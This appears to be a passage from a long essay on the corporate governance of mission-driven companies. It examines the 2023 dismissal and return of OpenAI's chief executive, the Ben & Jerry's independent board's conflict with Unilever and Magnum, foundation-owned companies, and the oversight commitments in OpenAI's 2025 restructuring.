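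At noon in California, the board dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as a director and published its decision. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their ability to do their job, but it gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). Brockman, whom the board had expected to stay as president, resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, who led much of the research, resigned that night, as did a handful of colleagues.

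By Saturday evening, Microsoft had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, including the shares that employees had not yet earned. That is an average of about $32 million for each of some 770 employees.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors were discussing a merger in which Anthropic would take over the company's leadership. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic that weekend, but did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger, the other directors were more open to it, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles that he could not identify. The idea had some basis in the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to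 avoid a race, even if investors got nothing, although Microsoft could probably have vetoed the merger with Anthropic.

On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return failed, the board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman. In an interview the next day, he said that "surprises are bad" and that OpenAI's governance would have to change (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*).

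About 700 of the 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations. Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

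On Tuesday, while Altman negotiated his return, he asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible new directors. Scott's reply about Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, was "strong, strong no", which GeekWire used as the title of its article. Nadella objected to her and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers too risky, but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started these conversations and that the board could have ignored them.

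Late on 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. The new board consisted of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became its chair. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. A week later, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

### What the directors knew and what they disclosed

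Toner first gave her reasons in detail on a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied to the board, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. PYMNTS reports that her main examples were that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his involvement in OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

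Altman disputes the general charge and has responded to some of the specific allegations. He described ChatGPT as a research preview built on existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. At the 2026 trial, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

Other witnesses supported parts of Toner's account. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had thought the nonprofit structure could resist investors, but it depended on managers keeping the board informed.

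When the directors voted, they had a long memo, complaints from senior managers and their own experience of hearing about things late, but they gave the public only one sentence of explanation.

However, the 52-page memo included second-hand claims that Sutskever had not checked. He testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor where Altman had previously worked, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to several other people whose experiences he described, because it "didn't occur" to him. He suggested in the memo that the board talk to two named colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge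 is.

Sutskever had some reason to be lenient toward OpenAI by then, because he still held a financial stake in it and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. But he confirmed that the memo had stated his view at the time and that he had thought dismissal was appropriate, and he did not withdraw the accusation.

WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired in December 2023, conducted the only formal inquiry. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board's statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without investigating fully, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it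 would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't require it, so the finding was not the acquittal some people took it for. It also leaves open whether dismissing Altman was wise.

OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under a deal that Altman himself proposed. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, and there is no public evidence that they influenced the findings. But people who wanted to know whether the old board had been right still could not see the evidence, and had to trust the new board's account of it.

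### Did safety play a part?

According to WilmerHale, the board's decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Lightcap told employees much the same the day after, and Shear said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Scott gave a different explanation in his email. He thought Sutskever resented how much computing power went to products instead of research, and was hurt when Altman promoted Pachocki, who had once worked for Sutskever. Scott also thought the independent directors were too inexperienced to resist Sutskever's case. Nadella also suspected "jealousies", and said at the trial that he had never got a clear answer from the directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Neither man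 took part in the board's discussions, and both worked for Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake.

Toner's complaint about safety processes suggests the opposite. So does an accusation in Sutskever's memo about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Sutskever wrote that Altman had misled Murati about whether a colleague thought the model needed to go before the company's deployment safety board. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that if Altman had skipped a safety review and misled people about it, the directors could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Musk's side had yet to prove. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

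These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because safety could have mattered to the directors without being the subject of their dispute with Altman. No public evidence shows that they considered a particular model too dangerous to release, or that they dismissed him to slow OpenAI down. But they relied largely on Altman for information about safety, so if they could not believe him, they could not know whether the company was following its own safety rules.

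The trial did not settle whether Altman deserved to lose his job, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Why an unexplained dismissal persuades so few people

Secrecy would have weakened the board even if its judgment had been good. Suppose that 5% of chief executives deserve removal, and that boards remove 80% of those who deserve it and 10% of those who do not. Out of 1,000 chief executives, boards would remove 40 of the 50 who deserve it and 95 of the 950 who do not. Someone who hears only that a board has removed its chief executive should therefore think there is about a 30% chance (40 in 135) that he deserved it.

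For an outsider, the removal raises the chance that the chief executive deserved to go, which was only 5% before. But most removals are still mistakes, even though the board judges most cases correctly, because chief executives who do not deserve to go far outnumber those who do.

The directors have seen the evidence and may reasonably be 90% sure. An employee who has not seen it may just as reasonably think they are probably wrong. The employee's answer also depends on what else they believe:

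| What the outsider assumes or sees | Deserved removals per 1,000 | Undeserved removals per 1,000 | Chance that the removal was deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The board wrongly removes only 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Only 1% of chief executives deserve removal | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| The board gives specific reasons | 24 | 19 | 56% |
| The board gives no specific reasons | 16 | 76 | 17% |

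The last two rows use the original figures plus the assumption that boards give specific reasons for 60% of deserved removals and 20% of undeserved ones, because a board with a weak case has less to publish. If a board gives no specific reasons, the chance that the removal was deserved then falls from 30% to 17%.

All these figures are invented, and unlike ordinary outsiders, many of OpenAI's employees knew Altman. Those who had worked happily with him probably started well below 5%. The directors also had reasons to say little. Publishing the screenshots would have exposed Murati as the source, and Altman's allies could have attacked the second-hand parts of the memo. But the directors could have asked outside lawyers to check the evidence before the vote and then published the lawyers' conclusions. OpenAI did something like this only after the vote, too late to help those directors.

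### How employees and a supplier defeated the board

Employees had another reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors began to withdraw and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

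Hart and Zingales blamed amoral drift on the threat of a takeover. OpenAI faced no such threat, because nobody could buy control of the nonprofit's board. The Harvard chapter argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also have a large financial stake in the company.

Start-ups create superstakeholders because they are short of cash and pay partly in equity. Employees on a fixed salary and suppliers who only want their bills paid gain little from a risky strategy and could lose a lot if the company fails. Equity gives them a share of the profits if it succeeds, which makes them more willing to take the risk. Employees also have a kind of power that most investors lack, because little of the company would remain if 700 of its 770 employees left, whereas a shareholder who sells is replaced by the buyer.

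Microsoft was an investor, a business partner and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power. Altman had said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. In January 2023, Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's coverage of the trial. Microsoft could also influence OpenAI outside a crisis. Murati's notes from 2022 recorded a revenue target of $100 million, which Altman had told employees they needed to hit to justify Microsoft's next investment.

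Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to resign believable. Someone who resigns alone gives up valuable shares and changes nothing. If a rich company promises to hire everyone and match what they would lose, signing a letter carries little risk, and hundreds of people can do it at once. Nadella said that hiring them was not what he had wanted, but that losing them to competitors would have been worse.

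The directors' last resort was to let OpenAI collapse. When executives warned them that this would happen without Altman and would betray the mission, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The remark shocked employees, but it followed from OpenAI's structure, because the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to the company's survival. The threat was weak in practice because the same researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, an ordinary profit-seeking corporation with no nonprofit above it and no cap on profits. A board that thought OpenAI was being run unsafely would have had little reason to prefer that outcome.

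The Harvard chapter says its account is partly speculation. Employees may have signed the letter to protect their shares, out of loyalty to Altman, because the board had shown them no evidence, or because everyone around them was signing. Sutskever signed and held valuable equity, but testified that he had not worried about losing it. If WilmerHale was right that the dispute was not about safety or the pace of development, nobody had to choose between profit and safety that week. The events are strong evidence that employees and a supplier can overrule a board with full legal authority, but weaker evidence that they did it for money.

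The chapter considers paying employees in shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals. But such shares typically pay out after three years, and some dangers would take longer to appear. Someone would also have to decide whether the company had met its goals, and employees would have to trust that decision even though they might not see the evidence for it.

### Too much power, too little, or power badly used?

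The obvious argument that the board had too much power is that four people who answered to nobody could dismiss the head of one of the world's most important AI companies in an afternoon. Scott complained that an employee of a normal company who disagreed with its chief executive's decisions would have to accept them or resign, whereas Sutskever could vote to remove the chief executive. Fried and Reiter's broader objection, that investors should not have to depend on self-appointed directors, also applies.

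But the directors of an ordinary corporation could have removed Altman by the same vote, and Schizer testified that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. Unlike ordinary shareholders, OpenAI's investors could not then vote the directors out. Yet the directors lost control in five days, faster than almost any shareholder vote could have removed them. They proved highly accountable to employees and Microsoft, neither of whom represented the public.

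The second reading is that the board had too little power. It could issue orders, but it did not control the computing power, the money or the loyalty of the staff, and it relied on the person it was supervising for most of its information. This explains why a mistake that another board might have survived was fatal here. This reading can be overstated, however, because the directors held out for several days and won some concessions. Altman accepted an investigation and returned without a board seat, which he regained only in March 2024, and D'Angelo remained a director.

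There is more direct evidence that the board used its power badly. WilmerHale and Sutskever, who had very different roles, both concluded that the directors had rushed, which Sutskever blamed on their inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, a serious misjudgment for someone who worked with them every day. The directors also put Murati in charge without making sure she would support them once the staff rebelled.

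Toner defended the decision to The Wall Street Journal, saying the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, and accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back, as Fortune (2023) reported. The directors also had some reason to act without warning. Even without notice, Altman won over about nine-tenths of the staff in three days, and with more time he might have stopped the vote altogether. But this reason for secrecy ended when he learned of the decision at noon on Friday. After that, the directors could no longer surprise him by withholding their reasons, and each day of silence made it harder for undecided employees to side with them.

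Bad execution is therefore the best explanation of why the board lost so quickly and completely. But a careful board might still have lost. A full investigation and a published explanation might have divided the staff, but OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft's servers, and employees would still have stood to gain as much from the share sale. A victory also would not have answered the complaint that the board had too much power. If the employees had given in, the same four people would have stayed in charge of OpenAI on the basis of a memo that nobody outside could check, and investors would still have been unable to vote them out.

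## Ben & Jerry's and foundation-owned companies: earlier boards that investors could not remove

OpenAI's directors lost control of the company within five days of using their power, but an older board of the same kind lasted much longer. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board with a majority of directors it could not remove. Unilever and the board kept their quarrels private for two decades, until the directors decided in 2021 to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. By early 2026, all the independent directors had gone.

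### What the directors could decide and what Unilever kept

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive politics part of the brand. By 1999, the company's shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought the company for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*, and became its only shareholder.

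Under the contracts, as Fried and Reiter describe them, Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, one with the chief executive, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could have a fellow independent director removed. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity, and decided where the company's charitable donations went.

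Unilever kept all other authority. It chose the chief executive after consulting one or two directors, and through the chief executive it controlled the staff, budget and daily operations. The independent directors therefore had much less formal power than OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal control of its company.

The two sets of powers overlapped. Closing a factory is an operational decision, but when the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy. By the directors' account, Unilever backed down. If so, a board that did not answer to investors protected people outside the company at its owner's expense, without a public dispute.

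### The West Bank decision and the sale to the licensee

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence in Israel and the territories it occupies since the late 1980s. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became the board's chair in 2018, also ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

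The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement, against the directors' wishes, saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors disowned it in a statement to NBC. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, so leaving the West Bank would have meant leaving Israel too.

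At least half a dozen American states with laws against boycotting Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's shareholders. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into struggling companies and presses them to change, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

By then, Unilever had settled with Zinger. In June 2022, it gave him the business in Israel and the occupied territories, along with rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, but not its English one. Zinger, a licensee who had been about to lose his contract, now owned the business and could sell the ice cream indefinitely.

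The independent directors sued Unilever days later, arguing that it had given away a brand they were supposed to protect. The two sides settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent, and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. Zinger kept the business. In November 2024, the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked the donations and stopped Ben & Jerry's from speaking about Israel on social media. Unilever denied the claims, and an arbitrator had already found that Unilever had acted reasonably in refusing to approve the first set of donations.

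### How Magnum replaced the independent directors

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. According to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, Unilever kept a 19.9% stake. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), the directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of the governance rules.

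Magnum could not vote these directors out, so it changed the rules on who could serve. The directors' protection then depended on whether they could enforce the 2000 agreement in court. On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports his view that the agreement did not let the independent directors or the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation sue on the company's behalf over who sits on the board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules.

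Five days later, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, found through a search firm. Under the 2000 agreement, the independent directors elect their own successors, but Magnum no longer recognised any of the previous ones. Cohen says Magnum appointed the new directors without authority. A spokeswoman for Ben & Jerry's says Magnum was not involved in the appointments, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*.

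In September, Magnum filed claims of its own against Mittal. It alleges that she appointed friends to the board and channelled about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to the Oakland Institute. Mittal's lawyers say Magnum is trying to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights, as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports. The allegations are unproven, but self-dealing is a danger on any board that chooses its own members.

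The brand has done well commercially since the old directors left. Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that sales have grown 9% so far this year. She adds that the foundation expects to close by the end of December because Magnum cut its funding, though Magnum disputes this account. Ben & Jerry's still campaigns on voting rights and refugees, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). None of this shows whether the new directors would defy Magnum over a cause that cost it a lot of money.

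### Why insulated directors might do too much

Most critics of insulated boards expect them to do too little, because the company needs money, its founders and employees own shares, and the directors gradually give in. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that the same directors may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter argue that directors who are meant to benefit humanity, and whom investors cannot dismiss for doing badly, are "agents without principals". A company can measure profit and reward directors for it, but it cannot write a contract that pays them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can say precisely what that requires. If such directors take a stand that costs investors billions, they lose nothing themselves, so they have little reason to check beforehand whether it will work.

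Directors whom investors cannot remove can hurt investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They say this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever's shareholders lost money and Zinger ended up with permanent rights. They say it happened again at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman returned, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left. They doubt that either crisis would have occurred if people with money at stake had appointed the directors.

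Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose a fully insulated board again. OpenAI did not really choose one, since it began as a nonprofit and could not easily give up that form. Of the two companies that did choose to insulate their directors, Ben & Jerry's ended up in open conflict with Unilever, and Anthropic included an investor override. In their summary of the paper, Fried and Reiter predict that any later company will copy Anthropic. Investors who know what happened to Unilever have good reason to ask for an override before they buy. Directors who know that investors can remove them will probably avoid provoking them, so investors may never have to use the override.

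Fried and Reiter also warn regulators not to count on companies to restrain themselves in this way. Even a well-run insulated board achieves little if rivals pursue the profitable projects it rejects.

### How much do two failures prove?

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's served for about 21 years before their first public breakdown, and OpenAI's mixed structure lasted nearly five. Together, they had two breakdowns in about 26 years, or one every 13 years. Fried and Reiter give no comparable figure for shareholder-elected boards, which also sometimes ruin companies, as Enron's did. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether insulated boards break down unusually often.

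It is also uncertain how much the boycott cost Unilever, though it clearly brought the company lawsuits and political trouble. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in July 2021, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it published disappointing results at about the same time. One of the news reports they cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. The largest divestment for which they give a figure, by New York's state pension fund, was $111 million, less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. When Jope announced his retirement in 2022, Reuters linked it to Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle", meaning Unilever's failed bid for the drug company's consumer health business. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

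The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is stronger for Ben & Jerry's than for OpenAI. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted the sales to stop, and the sales became permanent. They evidently did not see the transfer as a success, since they sued to prevent it, though they could argue that the company at least no longer licenses the business. The law firm WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had not dismissed Altman over product safety. Fried and Reiter reply that double trouble followed whatever the directors' motives were. They may be right about the damage, but if the directors were not trying to make OpenAI safer, the episode is weaker evidence of what happens when insulated directors pursue a mission too zealously.

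Whether the West Bank decision fell within Ben & Jerry's mission is also debatable. Fried and Reiter think it did not, because the 2000 agreement tied the directors to the company's "historical social mission", which covered matters such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk. The company's articles also called the mission "nonpartisan". But the same articles mentioned eliminating injustice in "international communities", which a later board could easily read as permission. The first independent directors had sat on the company's board before the sale, but Unilever had no say over who succeeded them or how those successors would interpret the mission 20 years later.

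*Social Mission Impossible*, an earlier law review article (2024), blames the owner instead. It argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is fatally exposed to an unrestrained parent company with other motives. On this view, the directors failed because they had too little power. They could announce the end of a licence, but Unilever controlled the website, the money and the lawyers, and could give the business away.

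The facts fit both the view that the directors had too much freedom and the view that they had too little power. The first implies that a future company should make directors easier to remove, and the second that it should give them control over staff and money, or at least a clear right to sue. The events of 2025 and 2026 favour the second view, because Magnum removed directors whom it supposedly could not remove, and most of their legal challenge failed. But more power would not have made the West Bank decision wiser, and might only have made it more expensive for Unilever.

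### Companies that foundations control

Self-selecting boards have controlled some large companies without any comparable crisis. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which also has public shareholders. Another foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. Lawyers and economists call such owners industrial or enterprise foundations. In the United States, a charitable trust that pays for a school holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey.

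These companies have prospered even though their controllers choose their own successors and do not answer to outside investors. This is a problem for the broadest version of Fried and Reiter's argument, because it means a lack of accountability to investors is not enough to cause double trouble.

Fried and Reiter reply that these foundations want much the same thing as other shareholders. The Hershey trustees need dividends for their school, and they would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated aims are to give the company a stable basis and to support medical research, diabetes hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. All but the first require a steady flow of cash from the company. Fried and Reiter cite Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who found that Novo Nordisk maximises its cash flow much as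 its competitors do.

The reply is persuasive, but it also limits what these companies' good record can prove. If foundation-owned companies outlast others, or earn as much, that is evidence that self-selecting boards can run a business competently and patiently, but not that they would give up $50 billion to spare outsiders a small chance of disaster, because their missions seldom require such a sacrifice. Better evidence would come from cases in which a foundation turned down a large profit for the sake of people outside the company, and from how those decisions worked out.

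The interests of a foundation and other investors are not identical even when both want money. In a study of Hershey that Fried and Reiter cite, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found evidence of agency costs, which are losses that arise when the people in control pursue their own preferences. Other mission-controlled companies avoid this conflict because they have no outside investors. Bosch's charitable foundation holds about 94% of the engineering company's equity, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. The clothing company Patagonia has a similar structure. A company could copy them only if it could pay for its growth without selling shares, which frontier AI developers have not managed to do.

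### What a foundation's own stake does to its judgment

A controlling body that owns part of the company loses money if its decisions go wrong. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had no stake in Unilever. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation received about $5 million a year, which did not depend on Unilever's share price. If the foundation had owned a quarter of Unilever, a $10 billion fall in Unilever's market value would have cost it $2.5 billion that it could have given away. Its trustees would then have had a strong reason to ask whether the West Bank decision would work.

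The same stake makes a foundation more interested in profit. Fried and Reiter note that directors who hand out a foundation's money gain influence when the company does well and lose influence when they turn down profitable projects.

This could lead a foundation's directors to approve the release worth $50 billion, even though its expected harm exceeds its expected gain. At a 0.1% risk of disaster, shareholders expect to gain $48.5 billion and outsiders expect to lose $100 billion. A foundation with a quarter of the shares expects about $12.1 billion, and the other shareholders expect $36.4 billion. If its directors value every dollar equally, they will refuse. But if they believe that a dollar of their grants does six times as much good as a dollar in anyone else's hands, they will count the foundation's share as worth $72.8 billion. Adding the other shareholders' gain makes $109 billion,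 which is more than the expected harm, so they will approve the release.

They might be right, if their grants are that good. But the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to the exchange, and the directors are judging the value of their own work. A controlling body with no stake avoids this temptation, but it also has less reason to notice the harm its mistakes cause.

### The case for and against an investor override

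An investor override protects the company from directors who are reckless, self-serving or too cautious. If directors refused the $50 billion release when the risk of disaster was only 0.01%, overruling them would benefit shareholders and society. An override may also make an independent board possible, if investors would otherwise refuse to fund the company.

Fried and Reiter concede that a shareholder override also weakens the directors' ability to carry out their mission. They expect investors not to use it when humanity is really in danger, whether because they agree with the directors or because they fear public criticism and government intervention. The release example suggests that this is too hopeful. When the chance of disaster is between one in 2,000 and one in 30, shareholders gain from the release and society loses, so shareholders who know the risk and care only about their returns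 will want to overrule a refusal. Those are also the risks for which a company most needs directors who do not answer to shareholders. Real shareholders would not know the risk, and they could see a refusal based on confidential tests as the kind of overreach an override is supposed to stop.

The damage can also occur without a vote. Directors who expect investors to remove them for blocking the release may approve it. Outsiders will then see no conflict between the board and its investors, and won't be able to tell whether the override deterred foolish decisions or necessary ones.

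Much depends on the size of the majority the override requires. Suppose that holders of a quarter of the shares would always side with cautious directors. If removal requires two-thirds of all shares, nearly nine-tenths of the other investors' shares must vote for it. If it requires 80%, the other investors cannot remove the directors. A high threshold therefore protects the directors only while enough shares belong to people who care about more than their returns. No threshold would have protected the board of Ben & Jerry's, because Unilever owned every share and could have used an override on its first day as owner.

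## OpenAI since 2025: a nonprofit parent supervised by two attorneys general

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation in return for 20 commitments on safety and nonprofit control. Both officials answer to voters, and OpenAI's investors and directors cannot remove them. They can go to court to enforce those commitments, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had to go to court themselves to defend the agreement that protected them, and a judge dismissed most of their claims.

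### How outside pressure kept the nonprofit in control

In 2024, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Its lawyers later argued in court that it had to become more commercial because advanced AI costs so much to develop, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also investigated.

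Charity law gave both attorneys general a reason to act. A charity has no shareholders who might object if its directors give away something valuable, so the state acts for the people the charity exists to help. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI gave up the plan in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Jennings's office says she and Bonta prompted the change, and OpenAI also mentioned its talks with them. OpenAI was under pressure from others too. Former employees had signed an open letter, Elon Musk was suing, and another group of critics had petitioned Bonta to step in. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) disputed the petition. It said it was complying fully with the law and noted that Musk was already making some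 of the same arguments in court.

The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they could ask a court to block the conversion on the public's behalf. After getting the concessions he wanted, Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the revised plan.

### What the Foundation owns and what it controls

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company beneath it is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the right to choose the directors. It also owns an ordinary financial stake, which Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put at about 26%, or $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft has no part in appointing directors, but it can still put pressure on OpenAI as a supplier of computing power,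 as it did in 2023.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Other shareholders could therefore also have the power to remove directors, though the Foundation would still choose the replacements. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation has these powers only while it keeps its Class N shares, which its board may give up.

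When OpenAI sells new shares, the Foundation keeps the same control but its financial stake shrinks. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

In exchange for this stake, the nonprofit gave up the profit cap, which entitled it to everything above the investors' maximum returns. Suppose those maximums totaled $1 trillion and were paid first. If OpenAI eventually produced $10 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old structure but would receive only $2.23 trillion from a 22.3% stake. If OpenAI produced $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing before and would receive $223 billion now. On these figures, the nonprofit receives more under the new structure only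 if OpenAI produces less than about $1.3 trillion. It also now gains from every profitable release, not only from extraordinary success.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI's most unusual promise is that its company directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary PBC must balance shareholders' interests against the public's.

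If the directors were deciding on the hypothetical $50 billion release, they would have to ignore the $48.5 billion that shareholders expect to gain. On its face, the rule also covers the Foundation's share of that gain, about $10.8 billion. They would have to ask whether the benefits to humanity justify a 0.1% chance of $100 trillion in harm.

However, OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. If directors treat a release as an ordinary product decision, they can again weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. They could also argue that the mission needs money, because OpenAI cannot make artificial general intelligence safe if a richer and less careful rival builds it first. The rule forbids directors to seek profit for shareholders, but it would be hard to stop them from seeking it on these grounds.

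The Safety and Security Committee, made up of Foundation directors, oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee already had much of this power. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

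The agreements make the committee harder to weaken. It must remain part of the nonprofit, its chair may not be a director of the company, and OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing its authority. In 2024, by contrast, the committee included Sam Altman, whose release decisions it was supposed to oversee. OpenAI noted his membership when it appointed Zico Kolter, now the chair.

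California's attorney general must also receive at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a significant reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin only when the notice includes all the material facts, and the attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Even so, 21 days is a short time to judge a complicated transaction. Jennings took more than a year to review the restructuring, with help from outside lawyers and a financial adviser.

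The notice does not give the attorney general a veto. OpenAI does not have to give notice before it releases a model, however dangerous, and the Foundation does not have to pay for experts to examine one. The attorney general must rely mainly on regular meetings, held every quarter with the company's senior managers and twice a year with Foundation directors.

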